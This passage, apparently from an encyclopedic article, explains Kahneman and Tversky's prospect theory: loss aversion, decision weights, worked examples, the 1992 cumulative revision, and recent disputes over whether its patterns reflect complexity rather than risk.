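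A dislike of even bets does not by itself contradict expected utility theory. Lejarraga and Hertwig (2022), in *Three theories of choice and their psychology of losses*, describe a man with €1,000 whose utility is the square root of his wealth. Winning €100 would add 1.54 to his utility and losing €100 would subtract 1.62, so he would refuse an even chance of either. Refusing small bets on very good terms is harder to explain under that theory. Kahneman and Tversky (1984), in *Choices, Values, and Frames*, report that most students in one sample would not stake $10 on a coin toss if they stood to win less than $30. A person with $1,000 and square-root utility would take the bet for any prize above about $10.05. In the same article, Kahneman and Tversky called the value function's steeper slope for losses "loss aversion", a term they had not used in 1979.

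The 1979 paper also cites Fishburn and Kochenberger's analysis of utility functions from thirty business decision makers in five studies. All but one of the functions were considerably steeper for losses than for gains. In *Acceptable losses* (2018), Eldad Yechiam argues that supporters of loss aversion over-interpreted this and other early work, since people gave extra weight to very large losses but often not to smaller ones. Kahneman described loss aversion as an intuition more than an experimental finding, according to Undark's *Among Social Scientists, a Vigorous Debate Over Loss Aversion* (2021). Later experiments provide better evidence than he and Tversky had in 1979. *Prospect theory's loss aversion is robust to stake size* (2023) reports that losses counted 1.25 to 1.45 times as much as gains, with only a slight decrease for small stakes.

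### Decision weights

Psychologists had used weights in place of probabilities since a 1948 experiment by Preston and Baratta. Wakker (2025) writes in *The History of Prospect Theory for Risk and Its Future for Ambiguity* that economists commonly dismissed that analysis as faulty. Kahneman and Tversky inferred several properties of the weights from their choice problems.

People give small probabilities more weight than their size warrants. In Problem 14, 72% of 72 respondents preferred a 1 in 1,000 chance of winning 5,000 to a sure gain of 5, the gamble's average payoff. This implies that π(.001) is greater than v(5)/v(5,000), which is greater than .001 because the value function is concave for gains. In Problem 14′, 83% preferred a sure loss of 5 to a 1 in 1,000 risk of losing 5,000, which leads to the same conclusion if the value function is convex for losses.

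Overweighting a probability is different from overestimating it, since people may know that the chance is exactly 1 in 1,000 and still give it extra weight when they choose. In everyday life, both may increase the influence of rare events.

The weights of p and 1 − p nonetheless add up to less than one, a property that Kahneman and Tversky call subcertainty. They derive it from the two majority choices in their version of Allais's paradox:

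Problem 1: v(2,400) > π(.66)v(2,400) + π(.33)v(2,500), and so [1 − π(.66)]v(2,400) > π(.33)v(2,500).

Problem 2: π(.33)v(2,500) > π(.34)v(2,400).

Together these imply 1 − π(.66) > π(.34), or π(.66) + π(.34) < 1. Subcertainty also means that preferences generally respond less to changes in probability than expected utility theory requires.

Explaining violations of the substitution axiom requires another property of the decision weights, subproportionality. If one probability is half of another, the ratio of their weights is closer to one when both are small, so halving a small probability reduces an option's value by a smaller proportion than halving a large one. Most people preferred a .90 chance of 3,000 to a .45 chance of 6,000 in Problem 7, but a .001 chance of 6,000 to a .002 chance of 3,000 in Problem 8. Both choices follow if v(3,000)/v(6,000) is greater than π(.45)/π(.90) but less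 than π(.001)/π(.002).

Decision weights change abruptly near probabilities of 0 and 1. Kahneman and Tversky illustrate this with an example from Zeckhauser. Suppose you have to play Russian roulette with a six-chamber revolver but can pay to remove one bullet. They say that most people would pay much more to go from one bullet to none than from four to three, although the chance of death falls by one sixth in both cases. On economic grounds, people should pay more to go from four to three, because money is worth less to someone who will probably not live to spend it.

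The abrupt changes may occur because there is a limit to how small a weight people can give an event if they give it any weight at all. During editing, however, people may drop a very unlikely event or treat a very likely one as certain. Kahneman and Tversky therefore expected people either to ignore or to overweight highly unlikely events, but did not say when each would happen.

### A worked example

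The paper contains no formulas for v or π, so the numbers here are invented for illustration. Let v(x) = x^0.88 for gains, π(.80) = .60, π(.25) = .29 and π(.20) = .26. These are close to what Tversky and Kahneman later estimated from the choices of 25 graduate students.

| Problem | Option | Value of the prize | Decision weight | Overall value |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 3 | 3,000 for sure | 1,148 | 1 | 1,148 |
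| 3 | 4,000 at .80 | 1,478 | .60 | 887 |
| 4 | 3,000 at .25 | 1,148 | .29 | 333 |
| 4 | 4,000 at .20 | 1,478 | .26 | 384 |

The sure 3,000 has the higher value in Problem 3 and the chance of 4,000 has the higher value in Problem 4, which matches the respondents' preferences. The decision weights account for most of this result. Even if v(x) were equal to x, the gamble in Problem 3 would be worth 2,400, against 3,000 for the sure option, and in Problem 4 the chance of 4,000 would be worth 1,040, against 870 for the chance of 3,000.

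The same numbers reproduce the majority choices for losses if the value of each loss is the negative of the value of an equal gain, multiplied by a constant because losses hurt more. The option with the higher value for gains then has the lower value for losses, whatever the constant, so both preferences reverse.

### Gambling and insurance

In prospect theory, attitudes to risk depend on both the value function v and the weighting function π. Someone prefers a chance p of winning x to receiving the average payoff, px, for certain if π(p)v(x) > v(px), or π(p) > v(px)/v(x). When v is concave, v(px)/v(x) is greater than p. People must therefore overweight a probability before they will gamble on it at fair odds, and slight overweighting may not be enough.

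With the invented numbers, a 20% chance of 4,000 is worth 384 and a sure 800, the gamble's average payoff, is worth 359, so the person gambles. A 25% chance of 3,000 is worth 333 and a sure 750, its average payoff, is worth 339, so the person takes the sure amount, even though the decision weight of .29 is higher than the probability of .25.

The same condition applies to insurance at a fair price. A person accepts a sure loss of px to avoid a chance p of losing x only if π(p) is greater than v(−px)/v(−x), which is again greater than p. The theory thus explains why people buy both lottery tickets and insurance. The curvature of the value function makes both less attractive, but both usually involve small probabilities, which people overweight.

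Overweighting also explains why students rejected probabilistic insurance. When people overweight a small risk, halving its probability reduces its weight by less than half. A policy that only halves the risk is therefore less attractive than full cover, even at half the initial premium.

Kahneman and Tversky wrote that their analysis "falls far short of a fully adequate account" of gambling and insurance. People often insure against events of moderate probability, as with medical insurance and service contracts, and sometimes ignore small risks of disaster entirely. Small changes in wording can also make insurance much more or less attractive. A fuller theory would have to include the value of feeling secure, social norms of prudence and people's dislike of many small payments.

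### Shifts of the reference point

The reference point is sometimes an expectation rather than a person's current wealth. An unexpected tax deduction from a monthly pay cheque feels like a loss, even though the employee still has more money than before payday. A business owner who does better than competitors in a slump may regard a small loss as a gain.

People may also be slow to adjust to a recent change in wealth. Kahneman and Tversky describe a person who has already lost 2,000 in a business venture and can now either gain 1,000 for sure or take an even chance of gaining 2,000 or nothing. Someone who has accepted the earlier loss sees two ways to gain. With the invented value function and π(.50) = .42, the sure 1,000 is worth 437 and the gamble 337, so this person takes the sure gain. Someone who still measures from their wealth before the loss sees a choice between a sure loss of 1,000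 and an even chance of losing 2,000 or breaking even. This person finds the gamble less painful, for the same reason as in the choices between losses above.

This could explain why people bet more on long shots as a day at the races goes on, since many of them are behind and want to break even. But the paper gives no way to measure whether someone has adjusted to a loss, so the theory can accommodate either choice by the investor after the fact.

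The reference point also shifts, to zero wealth, when people describe their options in terms of total wealth, as decision analysts recommend. Every outcome is then a gain, and the value function is probably concave throughout. Kahneman and Tversky thought describing options this way was perhaps the most effective way to stop people from taking risks to avoid losses. Writing later about business students, they added that such advice "is easier to give than to follow".

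Paying 10 for a 1% chance of 1,000 is financially the same as accepting a 1% chance of gaining 990 and a 99% chance of losing 10. But Kahneman and Tversky suggest that buyers value the ticket and its cost separately instead of subtracting the price from the prize, and that they give the cost full weight because it is certain. The theory therefore predicts that people will be less willing to buy a fair gamble than to accept an equivalent one with no separate price.

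### Limits of the 1979 theory

The equations cover at most two non-zero outcomes. In 1979 Kahneman and Tversky called the extension to any number of outcomes "straightforward", although they expected people to edit complicated options further. By 1992 they had acknowledged that the original weights did not extend readily to prospects with many outcomes. The weights can also result in a dominated option having the higher value, and the theory rules out choosing it only if people notice the dominance while editing.

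The theory also assumes that people know the probabilities. In most real decisions nobody states them, so the weights must apply to events, such as a fire or a rise in share prices. Kahneman and Tversky expected these weights to depend mainly on how likely people think the events are. People can misjudge this, an error that the questionnaires had excluded by stating the probabilities. Earlier work by Daniel Ellsberg and William Fellner suggested that vague probabilities would get lower weights than clear ones.

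The theory describes choices between given options, and people may behave differently when they have to name a price. Sarah Lichtenstein and Paul Slovic had found pairs of gambles in which people generally chose one but bid more for the other. Kahneman and Tversky concluded that researchers should measure values and decision weights from choices, even though asking for prices is more convenient.

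## Economists' reception, the 1992 revision, the Nobel prize and recent disputes

Thaler, an early reader of the draft, was one of the first economists to use the theory. In a 1980 article on consumer choice, he applied the value function to decisions without risk. One of his examples was a man who had bought wine for about $5 a bottle and refused to sell it for $100, though he never paid more than $35 for a bottle. If selling a bottle feels like a loss and buying one feels like a gain, a value function that is steeper for losses explains the gap between his selling and buying prices. Thaler called this the endowment effect. Kahneman later said that if behavioural economics had a founding father, it was Thaler.

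In 2025 the psychologist Uri Simonsohn, writing on the research-methods blog Data Colada, called the 1979 paper the most cited in the history of economics. Sugden (2024) argues in *Daniel Kahneman and the concept of the true self* that the paper's publication in *Econometrica* made it respectable in economics to test decision theories by experiment and to build new theories to explain the anomalies.

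Kahneman's explanation for the paper's reception among economists was that it had passed their "ritual tests of competence". He told Herfeld that he and Tversky had "played by the rules" of a field that utility theory dominated. Sugden goes further and compares the paper to the D-Day landings. He sees it as a carefully planned attempt by two psychologists to get economists to accept their ideas as economics. This contradicts Kahneman's statement that they had no wish to influence economics. The paper's algebra and appendix of axioms do not show who is right, because decision theorists in psychology would have expected them too.

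### Dominated options and the 1992 revision

The main technical objection to the 1979 theory was that its decision weights can give a dominated option the higher value. For example, one prospect offers a 40% chance of 100, and another offers a 20% chance of 100 and a 20% chance of 99. Both pay something 40% of the time, but the second sometimes pays 1 less, so nobody has a reason to prefer it. Suppose that π(.20) = .26, π(.40) = .37 and, as in the earlier example, v(x) = x^0.88.

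| Prospect | Value in 1979 | Value in 1992 |
|---|---|---|
| (100, .40) | .37 × 57.5 = 21.3 | .37 × 57.5 = 21.3 |
| (100, .20; 99, .20) | .26 × 57.5 + .26 × 57.0 = 29.8 | .26 × 57.5 + .11 × 57.0 = 21.2 |

Equation (1) gives the worse prospect a much higher value. Small probabilities get disproportionately large weights, so splitting a 40% chance into two 20% chances raises the total weight from .37 to .52.

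Kahneman and Tversky dealt with dominated options in 1979 through editing: people discard an option they notice is dominated. In 1982 the economist John Quiggin pointed out that this remedy permits circular preferences. Suppose a third option, a sure 40, is available, with a value of 25.7. By equation (1), a person prefers the split prospect to the sure 40, and the sure 40 to the 40% chance of 100. But when the two risky prospects appear side by side, the person sees that the split one is worse and chooses the other, so each option is preferred to one of the others and none is best.

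In cumulative prospect theory, their 1992 revision, Tversky and Kahneman attached weights to the chance of doing at least as well as a given outcome. For gains, one ranks the outcomes from best to worst, x₁, x₂ and so on. The weight of each is:

weight of xᵢ = π(p₁ + … + pᵢ) − π(p₁ + … + pᵢ₋₁)

In the example, the chance of winning 100 has a weight of .26 and the chance of winning at least 99 has a weight of .37, so the 99 prize gets a weight of only .37 − .26 = .11. Splitting a chance no longer creates extra weight, and making any prize smaller can only lower a prospect's value. For losses, the ranking starts from the worst outcome. Unlike the original weights, the method works for any number of outcomes. Quiggin had proposed this kind of weighting in the same 1982 article, and Starmer and Sugden had adapted it to gains and losses in 1989.

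The revision also used a single curve, shaped like an inverted S, in place of the long list of properties that the 1979 weights had to satisfy. For gains, Tversky and Kahneman used the formula π(p) = p^γ / (p^γ + (1 − p)^γ)^(1/γ) and estimated γ at .61, which produces the weights of .26 and .37 used here. The curve lies above the true probability for small chances and below it for large ones. Together with the value function, it implies a "fourfold pattern" in which people seek risk when a gain is unlikely or a loss is likely, and avoid it when a gain is likely or a loss is unlikely.

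The 1992 revision made the theory more consistent but removed some of its predictions. In 1986 Tversky and Kahneman had reported that many people chose dominated options when the wording hid the dominance, but not when it was obvious. The 1979 theory can explain both results. The 1992 equations rule out choosing a dominated option, so explaining the first result requires a separate account of how people misread the problem. The equations also rule out circular preferences, because they give each prospect a value that doesn't depend on the alternatives. In 1999 Chris Starmer published experimental evidence of the circular preferences that the 1979 theory predicts.

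Starmer and Sugden told Kahneman about this result that year and teased him that making the theory more rational had made it worse at describing people. They recall that he seemed pleased and unsurprised. "That was Amos," he said of the decision to drop the dominance rule. He had always liked the editing operations and thought Tversky had been too eager to appeal to economists. Starmer and Sugden, who are close colleagues, published this recollection of a private conversation 26 years later, and one of them had run the experiment it concerned. Their account fits Kahneman's praise of the editing phase in his Nobel essay, but he also co-authored the revision. They suppose he went along with it to win a wider audience for ideas like loss aversion.

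In 1992 Kahneman and Tversky also withdrew their 1979 claim that people normally correct such anomalies once they notice them. Sugden points out that they had offered no evidence for it. He considers that they may have made it because of pressure from a referee, or as a tactic to avoid arguing over what is rational and what people do at the same time.

By the 1990s, defenders of expected utility theory were arguing that people have consistent underlying preferences and discover them through practice and incentives, as the economist Charles Plott proposed. In a 1996 comment, Kahneman objected that Plott treated rational behaviour as needing no explanation and used psychology only to explain errors. Sugden and his colleagues then ran experiments in which people repeated the same tasks for real money, and found that violations of expected utility theory often persisted.

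Kahneman gave a more mixed picture in emails to Sugden in 2015, writing that some people who see that they have answered two versions of a question differently know which answer they prefer, while others do not. He and Tversky had observed informally that people were "dumbfounded" by the conflict when they had chosen one health policy described by lives saved and the opposite policy described by lives lost. Sugden reads the emails as a retraction of the 1979 claim.

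### The 2002 prize and Kahneman's view of economics

Tversky died in 1996. In 2002 Kahneman received the Nobel memorial prize in economics "for having integrated insights from psychological research into economic science". He shared it with Vernon Smith, an economist who had used laboratory experiments to test economic theories.

Kahneman's prize lecture barely mentioned economics. It was about intuition, particularly which thoughts come to mind easily and how they shape judgement before deliberate reasoning starts. Prospect theory appeared in one of five sections on experimental findings, where Kahneman introduced it with an example about how bright a patch looks against different backgrounds. For the version published in the *American Economic Review* in 2003, he changed the subtitle to "Psychology for Behavioral Economics" and added a good deal about research in that field.

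In a 2014 interview with Herfeld, Kahneman said that prospect theory was acceptable because it was "a pretty good theory in a very limited domain", namely choices between simple gambles, but important because of a few ideas that came with the formal theory, mainly the reference point and loss aversion. Thaler's wine example supports this view, since explaining it requires both of those ideas but not decision weights.

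Kahneman also thought that behavioural economists made too little progress because they started from a perfectly rational person and changed one assumption at a time. A new model would explain a new anomaly but often restore assumptions an earlier model had dropped. He made a similar complaint about economists who had proposed alternatives to expected utility theory. When Starmer and Sugden asked him in 2004 why accounts of behavioural economics left out this work, including their own theory of regret, he replied that the work was based on assumptions about rationality.

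Starmer and Sugden argue that this undervalues his predecessors. Their clearest example is the economist Jagdish Handa, who in 1977 published a theory in which people weight each amount of money by a function of its probability. Handa's function had the same inverted-S shape that Tversky and Kahneman adopted in 1992, and he took the idea from Preston and Baratta's 1948 experiment. He wrote that whether his main axiom held was an empirical question, unrelated to rationality. Markowitz, too, was mainly trying to explain why the same people gamble and buy insurance.

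Allais fits Kahneman's description better, since he presented his analysis as a theory of "the rational man". But his idea of rationality rested partly on what sensible people are observed to do, and he explained his paradox with an idea from consumer economics. Just as two goods can be worth more together than apart, chances that add up to a certainty can be worth more than the sum of their separate values. Starmer and Sugden are defending their own research programme, but the texts they cite support their argument. Prospect theory is a counterexample to the charge that studying one deviation at a time is unproductive, because it combined Markowitz's change to expected utility theory with Edwards's.

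### Similar choices without risk

A more recent dispute concerns whether the patterns that inspired prospect theory have much to do with risk. Oprea (2024), in *Decisions under Risk Are Decisions under Complexity*, showed people sets of 100 boxes containing money. In one task, 10 boxes held $25 each and the other 90 were empty. In the lottery version, a participant would receive the contents of one box opened at random. In the other version, which Oprea calls a deterministic mirror, the participant would receive the total in all the boxes divided by 100. That amount was exactly $2.50, so any other valuation was a mistake and could not reflect an attitude to risk.

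The main experiment had 184 online participants, who had a one-in-five chance of being paid for one of their decisions. Each valued 12 lotteries and the 12 matching mirrors by choosing between the boxes and a list of sure amounts that rose in steps of $1. Eight of the tasks tested for the fourfold pattern, using gains or losses of $25 with probabilities of 10%, 25%, 75% or 90%. Two others tested loss aversion by asking how large a gain people needed to accept an even chance of losing $10 or $15. In the mirror version of these, 50 boxes with −$10 and 50 with $14 would pay $2 for certain, with no risk of a loss.

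People made much the same choices in both versions. The fourfold pattern was about 97% as strong in the mirrors as in the lotteries, and loss aversion about 80% as strong. Participants who showed these patterns strongly in one version tended to do so in the other (a correlation of .62). Only 14% showed them in the lotteries but not in the mirrors. Oprea concluded that the patterns are largely mistakes people make when a value is hard to work out, and that policymakers should therefore not treat them as tastes to be respected.

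Banki, Simonsohn and colleagues (2025), in *Decisions under Risk Are Decisions under Complexity Comment*, reanalysed the data and attributed the results to a confusing experiment. Before the tasks, participants had answered four multiple-choice questions about a lottery and four about its mirror, retrying each until they got it right. Three quarters of them made at least one error. Among the rest, the median participant valued the mirrors correctly and the lotteries as prospect theory predicts. In the full sample, 21% of participants gave incoherent answers, such as valuing a 10% chance of $25 above a 90% chance of $25, compared with about 3% in earlier studies.

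Careless answers can also resemble prospect theory's predictions. Someone who picks an amount at random from the list will usually overvalue a mirror worth $2.50, because most of the amounts are higher, and undervalue one worth $22.50. This would produce the fourfold pattern in the mirrors. It would also produce a correlation between the two versions, because careless people would be careless in both.

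In his *Initial Reply to Banki, Simonsohn, Walatka and Wu* (2025), Oprea answered that the questions were meant to teach participants the rules, and that errors fell sharply as participants worked through them. He also showed that the result depended on using medians. Among participants who made no errors on the questions, the average valuations of the mirrors still differed from the correct amounts in the direction of prospect theory in every task, as did about three quarters of the mistaken valuations. Simonsohn (2025), in *"Complexity" 2*, responded that a few extreme answers influence averages too much. He pointed out that only 3% of these participants gave a value near the average for the $2.50 mirror.

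Oprea is right that some people who passed the test still made mistakes mostly in one direction, but carelessness could still explain this, since random answers to the $2.50 mirror would nearly always be too high. A better test is to have people choose between two options, as Kahneman and Tversky did, because random choices then split about 50:50 and cannot create a majority. Two early tests of this kind gave conflicting results. Oprea cites an experiment by Ferdinand Vieider in which people treated lotteries and mirrors almost identically, while George Wu, one of the critics, found large differences when the instructions were clear.

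*When Are Decisions Improvable?*, by Bernheim, Lucia and colleagues (2026), is the most extensive test so far, with more than 4,000 participants across several experiments. In a version of Problems 3 and 4, people chose between a sure amount and a chance of winning $30, and then between the same prizes with the chance of winning each cut to a fifth of its original level. The sure amount was $1 above the gamble's average payoff in half of the tasks and $1 below it in the others, so a person who cared only about average payoffs would choose it half the time. There were also riskless versions, in which each option paid a fixed sum that people had to calculate from the same numbers.

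In the table, the certainty effect is the percentage-point fall in safe choices when neither option is certain. For the riskless tasks, "safe" means the option that corresponds to the sure amount.

| Experiment | Safe choices, with risk | Certainty effect, with risk | "Safe" choices, no risk | "Certainty effect", no risk |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Main experiment, no check before choosing | 76% | 17 | 64% | 14 |
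| Main experiment, participants first wrote down chances and payments | 74% | 15 | 55% | 6 |
| Oprea's format | 78% | 14 | 60% | 4 |
| Oprea's format, with reminders that there was no risk | 76% | 10 | 53% | 2 |
| Oprea's format, participants with no comprehension errors | 81% | 16 | 49% | 0 |

The first row resembles Oprea's finding, with similar patterns in both kinds of task. The patterns in the riskless tasks mostly disappeared once people understood there was no risk, while those in the risky tasks remained. Bernheim and colleagues conclude that people mainly mistook the riskless tasks for gambles. Participants who made no comprehension errors showed the patterns in the risky tasks slightly more than others did. This counts against the objection that these participants are simply better at arithmetic and so cope better with complexity, because if complexity also caused the patterns in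 the risky tasks, they should have shown them less. The experiments did not include losses, so they do not test Oprea's result on loss aversion.

Researchers also disagree about what Oprea's findings would mean for prospect theory if they held up. In *Reply to Data Colada*, Oprea denied wanting to replace the theory with complexity, and said that researchers had long been unsure what it describes. The decision theorist Peter Wakker accepts that people can show the same patterns without risk, but argues that this supports the theory. In *Relating Risky to Riskless Preferences, and Their Joint Irrationality* (2025), he points out that Kahneman and Tversky based the value function on how people perceive brightness, loudness and temperature, and cited a study of gains and losses that involved no risk. They had also called the consequences of their theory "normatively unacceptable", so evidence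 that people are making mistakes does not refute them. Wakker's case is strongest for the value function, because the 1979 passages he quotes about riskless judgements concern only that function. They don't show whether people would misweight a plain percentage as they do a probability.
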